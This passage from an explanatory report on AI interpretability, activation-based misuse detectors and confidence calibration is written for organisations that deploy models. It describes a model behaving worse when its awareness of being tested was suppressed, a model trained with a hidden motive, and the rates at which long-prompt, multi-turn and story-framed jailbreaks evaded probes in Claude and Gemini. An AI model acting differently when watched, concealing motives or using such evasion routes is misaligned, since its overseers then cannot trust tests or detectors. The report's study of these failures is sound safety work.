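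The strongest evidence on hidden failures comes from Anthropic's safety tests. In the Jacobian lens study, removing internal signs that a model recognised a test sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the unaltered model had not shown. This finding is more valuable than the two predictions about Haiku because ordinary tests had missed the behaviour. However, an altered model may do things that the original never would, so developers still need to find out whether the behaviour occurs in real use.

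Anthropic has also measured how often its written readouts help uncover a planted problem. Researchers trained a version of Haiku with a hidden motive that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with the readouts identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them. Even with the readouts, at least 85% of the audits failed, so a deployer has little reason to feel reassured if such an audit finds nothing. Lindsey and colleagues thought circuit tracing would also very likely miss important problems.

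Barez and colleagues propose a more direct measure of whether an explanation is useful. Some people receive the explanation and others do not, and both groups predict how the model will behave on new inputs. For the library, the test could tell only some librarians the finding about familiar names, then ask all of them to predict which authors a model will invent papers for. A fair version would also give the second group the same amount of time to try questions on the model, since most deployers can do that instead.

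## Detectors built on a model's internal signals

A deployer can also benefit from interpretability research without reading any explanations. If harmful requests leave a recognisable pattern in a model's activations, the developer can build a detector for that pattern and run it on every conversation. The deployer then has a working safeguard but still needs to know how often it fails.

### Two ways to read an activation

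The simplest detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers. With only three, an activation might be (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe with weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and a constant of −0.5 would give

1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1,

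which converts to a score of 0.73. The developer chooses a threshold, so this request would raise an alert at 0.5 but not at 0.9.

Training a probe means finding weights that separate labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. Barez and colleagues recount that earlier, between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes mostly to find out what information, such as grammatical categories, a model's activations contained. Probes are attractive as safeguards mainly because they need little extra computation, since the model has already computed the activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small separate language model over the same text takes about 8 billion per token.

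A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Suppose activations have two numbers and the list has three features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be written as 1.2 × A + 1.6 × B or as 2 × C. As in circuit tracing, training favours accurate rebuilding with few features, so the autoencoder should use C alone. If C is active mainly in passages about poison, researchers can label it "poison" and use its strength, here 2, as a detector. The method also loses some information. An activation of (1.2, 1.7) might still be rebuilt as 2 × C, losing 0.1 from the second number.

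Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

By 2024, many interpretability researchers were working on sparse autoencoders without a good way to tell whether the features they found were the right ones. A team at Google DeepMind tested the autoencoders on a practical task, detecting requests with harmful intent. The team expected a probe built on a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in its training data, and so work better on unfamiliar prompts than a plain probe.

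Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They used the open model Gemma 2 9B and made the new prompts differ from the training prompts in several ways. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's refusals, and some harmful-looking requests included an instruction that made them harmless.

| | Training prompts | New prompts |
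|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | From the HarmBench collection | From the AdvBench collection |
| Harmless requests | Ordinary instructions from Alpaca | Requests that only look toxic, and ordinary chat |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role-play and a string of odd characters | Two others |
| Innocent versions | "How many words are in this text?"; "ignore this item" | "Repeat this in capitals"; "find synonyms" |
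| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The plain probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features fit them and did well on the validation prompts, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the new ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap.

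Information lost by the autoencoder explains part of the result. The researchers also trained a plain probe on activations that the autoencoder had rebuilt from all its active features, and this lowered the AUC on the new prompts by 0.048, to about 0.95. That drop matters when harmful requests are rare. If there are 999 harmless requests for each harmful one, the average number of harmless requests that score higher than the harmful one rises from about one at an AUC of 0.999 to about 50 at 0.95.

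The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. That also helped the plain probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns, so the comparison somewhat understates what autoencoders can contribute.

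Smith and colleagues could not tell why the features did worse. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have failed to learn the right ones. The researchers decided to put less work into improving the method for the time being, but said that this result alone would not have persuaded them. Other groups had reported similarly disappointing results at about the same time.

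One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested a much wider range of classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They also found that simple methods could match the autoencoders at spotting accidental patterns in data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from features they had chosen, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. This is stronger evidence of a fault in the method than the DeepMind result because the correct features were known, though real activations may be easier or harder than the artificial ones.

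Some studies have reported better results for autoencoder features. Anthropic researchers found that these features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology when they used each feature's highest value in the prompt. A critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), points out that such findings do not necessarily contradict the negative ones, since the studies differ in how they combine tokens, select features and choose a baseline. In Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison, much of the apparent advantage disappeared when the plain probe could also use the whole prompt. So far, a developer who already knows what to detect has little reason to build the detector from autoencoder features.

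### Probes in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's researchers designed a probe-based system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a linear probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing. The score is a running average over recent tokens, so a single alarming word does not raise an alert. If the score passes a threshold, a small language model trained as a second classifier examines the exchange. The final decision weights the two classifiers' scores almost equally.

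From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial in which the verdicts do not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of requests to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all requests. Even if every refusal was a mistake, it would have wrongly refused only 1 in 2,000 requests. An earlier version without the probe refused slightly less, 0.036%, but used about eight times as much computing.

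The probe saved money, and it also tended to make different mistakes from the second classifier, so the two together stopped more attacks than either did alone. People paid to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness. But the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, which a biology company would want to know.

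Google DeepMind used its own research on probes to add detectors for cyberattack requests to Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues report error rates for many detector designs by type of prompt. The table compares a simple linear probe, the more elaborate probe they selected, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt.

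| Type of prompt | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
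| Requests hidden in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averages its score over the whole text. A harmful sentence of 20 tokens hardly changes an average over several hundred thousand. The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. The near-perfect score from March 2025 doesn't cover this case, because that experiment included unfamiliar jailbreaks but no prompts of this length.

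Some of the smaller differences in the table mean little. The published rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so they seem to come from 61 conversations. If so, the simple probe wrongly flagged five of them and the selected probe wrongly flagged seven.

Kramár and colleagues got their best results by relying on the probe when its score was very high or very low and sending the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave fewer errors than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. They warn that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

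### What a deployer needs to know about a detector

Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, about 9%, are right. In general, if a share *r* of requests is harmful, the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of correct alerts is

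*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

If 1 request in 20 were harmful, the same detector would be right in 83% of its alerts. A developer's test set often contains about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, so a detector can look far more precise in testing than it will be in use.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on what an alert does. If it closes the customer's account, more than nine in ten closures will be unjustified. If it only triggers a second check, the result may be very good. A second classifier that cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the real ones would leave about 10 false alarms and 90 correct ones. The system would then miss 10 harmful requests in 100 instead of 5. A deployer therefore needs to know the error rates for the whole system and whether a flagged request is refused, sent to a different model or reviewed by a person.

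False alarm rates also depend on the deployer's users. At the rates in Google's test, a company that sends 100,000 ordinary coding requests would see about 700 false alarms, while a company that trains security staff could see 6,700 on the same number of short questions. The difference is partly due to how Kramár and colleagues set the threshold. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests 25 times the weight of false alarms on security questions. That suits a product with millions of general users, but the training company would have chosen a different weighting.

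A deployer can measure false alarms without access to the activations by sending harmless requests of its usual kind and counting how many the system blocks. If none of 3,000 requests is blocked, the rule of three from the first section gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. Measuring misses is much harder because it takes realistic harmful requests, which the developer may forbid. The deployer therefore has to rely on the developer's tests, and should check what the developer counted. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues report that a probe on the model Beam caught 93.1% of harmful passages, against 72.7% for a language model that read the text. They had set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions from a deliberately difficult set. Because the catch rate is measured over passages and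 the 5% limit over sessions, a deployer cannot put both into the formula above.

A deployer also has to know what the detector covers. Anthropic's system is designed to detect when a model is helping with certain weapons, and the Gemini probes examine users' messages but not the model's answers. Neither would warn an accountancy firm about a wrong figure. Researchers also train probes to estimate whether an answer is correct, but these are separate detectors with their own error rates.

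Updating a model can change how often its detector raises false alarms. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined what happens when developers update a model but keep the old probe and threshold. After harmless updates, the AUC hardly changed, but the false-alarm rate often did. If an update raises every score slightly, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless requests pass the threshold. In the example above, a rise in false alarms from 1% to 2% would cut the share of correct alerts from 9% to under 5%. Checking the AUC missed most of these failures, but running a trusted set of harmless prompts through the detector caught most of them.

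Smaller technical changes seem to matter less. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes and ran them under different hardware settings, such as numerical precision, and few of their verdicts changed. While a model was writing an answer, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the model had produced different words. When the words were the same, about 0.1% changed. If a customer repeats a blocked request and gets through, the model has therefore probably written a different answer, which doesn't prove that the first block was a mistake.

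Probes are a real contribution from research on models' internals. They help protect against harmful requests, but a developer cannot tell from a probe's weights why a request looks harmful.

### How much understanding to aim for

The success of plain probes has sharpened a disagreement about whether researchers should keep trying to explain models in detail. Amodei argues that this work is urgent because a model may learn to deceive people without anyone intending it, and developers would then need to look inside it because its outward behaviour would be unreliable evidence. He also thinks that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical work because nobody can put firm limits on its errors. He hopes for something like an MRI scan that would reveal most of a model's faults, and in 2025 he expected it within five to ten years. But he thought models equal to a "country of geniuses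 in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence and set Anthropic a goal for 2027: "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

The best support for Amodei since then comes from the experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Without access to the activations, Anthropic might have trusted the 0% figure. But the 2027 goal still looks distant. In the previous section's audits of a model with a hidden motive, written readouts of the activations led to the right answer in at most 15% of attempts.

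Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by following single molecules. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a model that takes up terabytes into a paragraph without losing the unusual cases, where the risks often lie. They also review a decade of methods that looked promising at first. One technique for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same pictures after researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Other researchers spent months tracing how a large model did one task, but their explanation held up less well when the format changed slightly.

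The compression argument is a convincing case against a short and complete explanation, but a partial one may still be useful. Their claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is hard to maintain after the Sonnet 4.5 result, though that result fits their proposal rather well. They want researchers to work from the top down, directly measuring and adjusting patterns spread across many neurons. The method that worked best on Sonnet 4.5 was of this kind. It used a single direction in the activations, which the researchers obtained by comparing two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

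Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and was a prominent advocate of detailed explanation, has moved to a position between the two. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says Nanda now sees the most ambitious version as "probably dead". In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues against his earlier view that interpretability could be relied on for highly reliable safeguards. His team now recommends choosing a concrete task that tracks a real safety problem, starting with the simplest method, and developing a complicated one only if that fails.

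The main evidence for this approach is the team's history. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 making autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned far more from the experiment on harmful intent. The team still finds autoencoders helpful for discovering things nobody was looking for. It also acknowledges that results on a task can be misleading, since a lie detector might do well on a test by catching only models that openly write about lying, and then fail on more careful deception.

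One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that demanding a practical payoff within ten years discourages major discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps.

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, defends the goal of complete understanding in *an ambitious vision for interpretability*. He mainly argues that a safeguard that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning, particularly on future models that differ from today's. He also argues that the field can measure progress, because researchers can test whether a circuit is enough to perform a task and count its parts. A well-known 2022 explanation of one simple language task involved more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels between them. Gao's team can now explain tasks of similar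 difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

That is a large improvement, but Gao's team achieved it by training new models with very few connections rather than by explaining an existing one. Gao hopes the approach will lead to a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018. He says every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised. A critical reply to his post argues that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who leaves some out cannot be sure the omitted detail is unimportant.

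Gao's warning applies to the detectors companies use today. The simple Gemini probe worked on short prompts and failed on long ones, so a developer who tested only short prompts would have missed the failure. But Kramár and colleagues found it by testing longer prompts, and they could fix it once they saw how the probe averaged its scores, without explaining how Gemini recognises an attack.

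## Confidence estimates from language models

To catch wrong figures in its spreadsheets, an accountancy firm needs a number with each answer that shows how likely the answer is to be right. The detectors in Claude and Gemini don't catch these errors. Confidence indicators were among the features that people in Smith and colleagues' survey most wanted but didn't have. Anyone can ask a language model how sure it is, but the number it gives may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

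### Accuracy, calibration and separation

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into groups with similar confidence. In each group, they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|.

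Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 0 points. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 0 = 7.5 points.

That average can understate the problem. If a check costs $2 and an error costs $20, the checking rule from the first section gives a threshold of 90%. A firm that trusted the model's labels would check the 60% answers and accept the 95% ones unchecked, but only the 95% answers have a gap. Errors in those answers would cost the firm an average of $4 per answer, twice the cost of a check.

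The table compares this model with two other invented models with the same accuracy. The AUC, also used for the sepsis models, is here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

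| Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 60%, as above | 70% | 7.5 points | 0.62 | 0.211 |
| 70% on every answer | 70% | 0 points | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 99% on right answers, 92% on wrong ones | 70% | 27 points | 1.00 | 0.254 |

A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a firm choose which answers to check. A model that states 99% when it is right and 92% when it is wrong is extremely overconfident. Once the firm knows this, though, it can catch every error by checking the answers below 99%.

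The ECE depends on how researchers group the answers, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. They prefer the Brier score, which needs no groups and on average rewards a model most for stating its real estimate. However, the Brier score combines several qualities into one number. The first two models in the table have almost the same Brier score, although only the first gives any hint about which answers to check.

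### Why models guess

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could partly assess their own knowledge. According to the summary in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), the models tended to be more confident in their correct answers, but not always.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that training could damage a model's calibration, meaning how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy, but afterwards they matched much less well. *Position* (2026) reviews later studies, which found that models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests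 that models learn to sound sure partly because people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones.

Adam Kalai and colleagues give a broader explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that learns to imitate text will produce false statements wherever it cannot tell them from true ones. For instance, it may have seen thousands of birthdays without learning a particular person's. Later training could teach it to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0. The table shows how a penalty for wrong answers changes this.

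| Chance that a guess is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, one point off per error | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

When a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. If a model has a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, guessing earns it about 100 points and produces about 900 false statements. Kalai and colleagues compare models that guess to students taking a hard exam. They want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding another hallucination test would not remove the incentive to guess on the leaderboards.

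*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between answering and abstaining.

But guessing cannot explain every wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also repeat common human misconceptions and make errors that contradict a document in the prompt rather than facts about the world. A penalty for guessing may do little about a false belief the model has learned thoroughly. For the accountancy firm, contradicting the document is the bigger worry, since the right figure is in the filing. Wrong answers may also come from a fault in the mechanism that controls whether the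 model answers, as when Haiku recognised a familiar name and invented a paper. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) studies such a mechanism in ten open models.

### Measurements from 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark of difficult factual questions about business, law, health, science and other subjects. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include refusals and partial answers.

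The table combines those results with Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, assuming the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 7% |
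| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 69% | about 24% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 59% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | – | 55% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 4% | – |

Astra's 59% hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, so it does not mean that most of its answers are false. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on this benchmark. If Astra got 70% of the questions right (an invented figure), it would have given wrong answers to 59% of the other 30%, or about 18% of all the questions. The last column is closer to what a deployer needs, but Artificial Analysis does not feature it prominently.

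Whether Carbon or Fable 5.1 is better depends on the user. Out of 100 questions, Fable gives about nine more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Carbon, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 54% as much harm as a right answer does good. That could be true for a novelist looking for ideas, but it is unlikely to be true for a law firm.

These models have improved a great deal in a year. In November 2025, the best model had a net score only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Version 1.1 has since made the test harder by removing questions that most models could answer, so the error rates are probably much higher than in ordinary office work. Memorisation does not seem to explain the gains, because 86 models scored nearly the same on the public questions as on the private ones.

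The benchmark measures whether a model answers, but not how confident it says it is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested stated confidence in a July 2026 study. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and asked 15 models three times for an answer and a probability. Some questions needed careful arithmetic or a mental picture of moving objects. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for something practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

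With four options per question, a model that guessed at random and honestly stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367, although it was newer than several models that beat it. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so their similar Brier scores suggest that the volunteer was better at knowing which answers to doubt.

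The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The top two scores both round to 0.103, so comparing them is weak evidence for this conclusion, and the five models below the guesser are better evidence. The scores of some OpenAI and Google models also partly reflect copyright policy, because these models often declined to quote a book and the researchers counted each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence. All 15 models are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, and Flash-Lite shows that a newer model can be worse calibrated, so a deployer cannot assume the results apply to newer models.

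System cards could supply current calibration figures, but Anthropic's have not done so in a form that fits the checking rule. The September card for version 5.1 has a section on honesty and hallucinations, with headings for factual errors, honesty under pressure, bias towards the model's own work and copied answers, but none for calibration. The April card for Mythos Preview has headings for factual errors in several languages, questions with false premises and invented inputs, but also none for calibration. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the April card, lists calibration among the qualities the card counts as honesty. The 5.2 card includes a warning that the model misjudges novelty, but no rate.

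A more useful entry would state the task, the version, and how many answers were right at each level of confidence. For an imaginary model, it might read: "Version 2.1 was tested on extracting figures from English company filings. It gave 1,200 answers with a confidence of 95% or more, of which 1,164 were right. It gave 500 answers with a confidence of 80% to 94%, of which 390 were right." A firm that requires 98% accuracy would see that it needs to check even the top group, where 97% of answers were right.

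### Four sources of confidence

A deployer can get a confidence estimate in four ways.

| Source | Access needed | Extra cost | A typical way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An open model, or an API that reveals them | Almost none, or one short request | Post-training distorts them |
| Stated confidence | Any chat window | A few words per answer | The number is high whether the answer is right or wrong |
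| Agreement among repeated answers | Any chat window | One full answer per repeat | The model repeats the same mistake |
| Probe on activations | The activations, and labelled answers for training | Less than generating one token, after training | The probe learns accidental patterns in its training questions |

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before it produces one. The probability of an answer's own words is a poor guide to the model's confidence in the answer, because it reflects uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the fact. Researchers therefore often show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability of "True", a measure called P(True). *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes this procedure, in which the researchers request the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Many commercial APIs do not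 provide these probabilities.

Token probabilities can also refine a stated confidence. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model begins to write a number such as "0.9", and the researchers take an average over all the digits it might have written next. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If the model gives a probability of 60% to the digit 9, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5, the result is

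0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88.

Someone who saw only the written 9 would miss the model's doubt.

Stated confidence is the only confidence estimate that costs almost nothing and works with any model. In the July study, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range of probabilities and stated clearly higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones. Small models are much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated close to the maximum confidence in more than 90% of cases, whether or not they were right. A firm that runs a small model on its own computers for privacy should be especially wary of the model's stated confidence.

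Agreement methods estimate confidence by asking a model the same question several times, because a model that is guessing will often give different answers. If nine of ten attempts produce the same total, the confidence is 90%. But a model that overlooks the same minus sign every time will get 100% confidence for a wrong answer. Repeated attempts also multiply the cost, and the method is hard to apply to a letter or a summary, where no two attempts have the same wording.

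*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on the small model GPT-4.1 mini. On 50 difficult science questions, agreement correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31), followed by stated confidence (0.21) and P(True) (0.19). But stated confidence did best when the researchers kept only the most confident answers and counted the errors among them, a test closer to a deployer's problem. With only 50 questions, chance could explain all these differences. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the model stated a usable confidence only three times, averaging 92%, although it got almost none of the problems right. The researchers conclude that no single signal was reliable enough for deciding when to abstain.

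Probes can find information in a model's activations that the model does not put into words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* recounts that probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where small models' stated confidence was little better than chance. Given one right and one wrong answer, a probe with an AUC of 0.7 would still rank the wrong one higher 30% of the time. The paper also describes work by Miao and Ungar, who found that the activation directions for being right and for stating high confidence are unrelated. This would explain why a model's stated confidence can fail to reflect the information in its activations.

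*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes with other methods of estimating confidence on three models and seven datasets. The probe was generally the most effective on two of the models, but stated confidence did best on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A firm that uses a model through an API cannot train a probe, so only the developer could provide one.

Unfamiliar tasks are the hardest case for all these methods, and deployers meet them often. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the paper that averaged over digits, also trained its model further to improve calibration. On tasks like those in the training, confidence from token probabilities then reached an AUC of 0.88. On unfamiliar tasks, the training lowered its Brier score from 0.312 to 0.228. Stating 50% for every answer would have scored 0.25, so the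 token probabilities went from worse than that baseline to slightly better.

The researchers also combined agreement with stated confidence by taking the most common of several answers and averaging the confidence the model had stated for it. After the extra training, the ECE was about 10 points on familiar tasks and 18 on unfamiliar ones. A probe may do no better on new material. The simple Gemini probe, although it was built for a different task, missed nearly every attack in very long prompts.

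### A local test

A deployer can find out a good deal for itself. Suppose the accountancy firm draws 400 representative cases at random from its recent work, with figures that its staff have confirmed, and the model gets 360 right. Its accuracy is 90%, and the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 points. The true rate on such cases is probably between 87% and 93%. For a firm with a 98% threshold, that settles the matter, and it should pay for the checks. A firm with a 90% threshold would still not know, and would need 1,600 cases to halve the margin.

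Somebody should read the 40 errors before blaming the model for all of them. Software that looks for an exact match will mark "€1.2m" wrong if the answer key has "€1,200,000". If ten of the errors were valid answers like this, the accuracy would be 92.5%.

The firm can learn more from the same 400 cases if it also records the model's stated confidence. Suppose the model stated at least 95% confidence in 250 answers, and 245 of those were right (98%), while only 115 of the other 150 were right (77%). If a check costs $2 and an error $40, checking is worthwhile when accuracy is below 95%. If the firm knew only the average accuracy (90%), it would check everything, at a cost of $800. If it knew the accuracy of each group, it would spend $300 on checking the 150 less confident answers and lose $200 to the five errors among the rest, for a total of $500, saving $300.

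That saving is less certain than it looks. With 250 answers, the true accuracy of the confident group could be from about 95% to 99%, so the firm has only just enough evidence to stop checking that group's answers. It should also choose the cut-off before it sees the results, because out of ten possible cut-offs, one will probably look good by luck.

When the confidence levels are wrong but in the right order, the firm can relabel them. If answers at 95% are right 80% of the time, it can treat 95% as 80%. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* reports that isotonic regression, a standard relabelling method, improved both stated confidence and P(True). Relabelling would make the first model in this section perfectly calibrated, but its AUC would stay at 0.62. Relabelling would also do nothing for a model that states 95% every time.

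The test provides little information about rare failures. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 cases has only a 33% chance of appearing among 400. If the firm sees no example of it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.75% on its rate, which could still mean 750 cases in 100,000. This matters when the mistake is expensive. A $10,000 mistake that happens once in 1,000 cases would cost an average of $10 per case, five times as much as a check. The firm would do better to list the mistakes it could not afford, write cases designed to provoke them, and keep those results separate from the 90%.

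The 3-point margin also applies only if future cases resemble the 400. Suppose 5% of those 400 were scanned documents, on which the model was right 60% of the time. If a new client raised that share to 30%, overall accuracy would fall to about 82% without any change in the model.

When the developer changes the model, the confidence levels may shift even if accuracy does not. A new version might give 95% confidence where the old one gave 85%, and more answers would then go unchecked. The firm can watch for this without knowing the right answers by tracking the share of answers with at least 95% confidence, which was 62.5% in the test. If that share rises to 80% one week while the work is much the same, the firm should go back to checking every answer until it has repeated the test.

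## Explanations of single decisions: a refused loan

A tested confidence figure helps a deployer decide which outputs to check, but it does not explain them. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know why, and the loan officer may want to know before signing the letter. Banks and other deployers mostly rely on post-hoc explanations for this. Providers are also most likely to use such explanations to meet the explanation items in Article 13 of the AI Act.

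Günther and colleagues use a made-up loan application to show how such an explanation can mislead. A bank's model uses each applicant's age, yearly income and account balance. It rejects a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and suggests she raise it to $14,000 and reapply.

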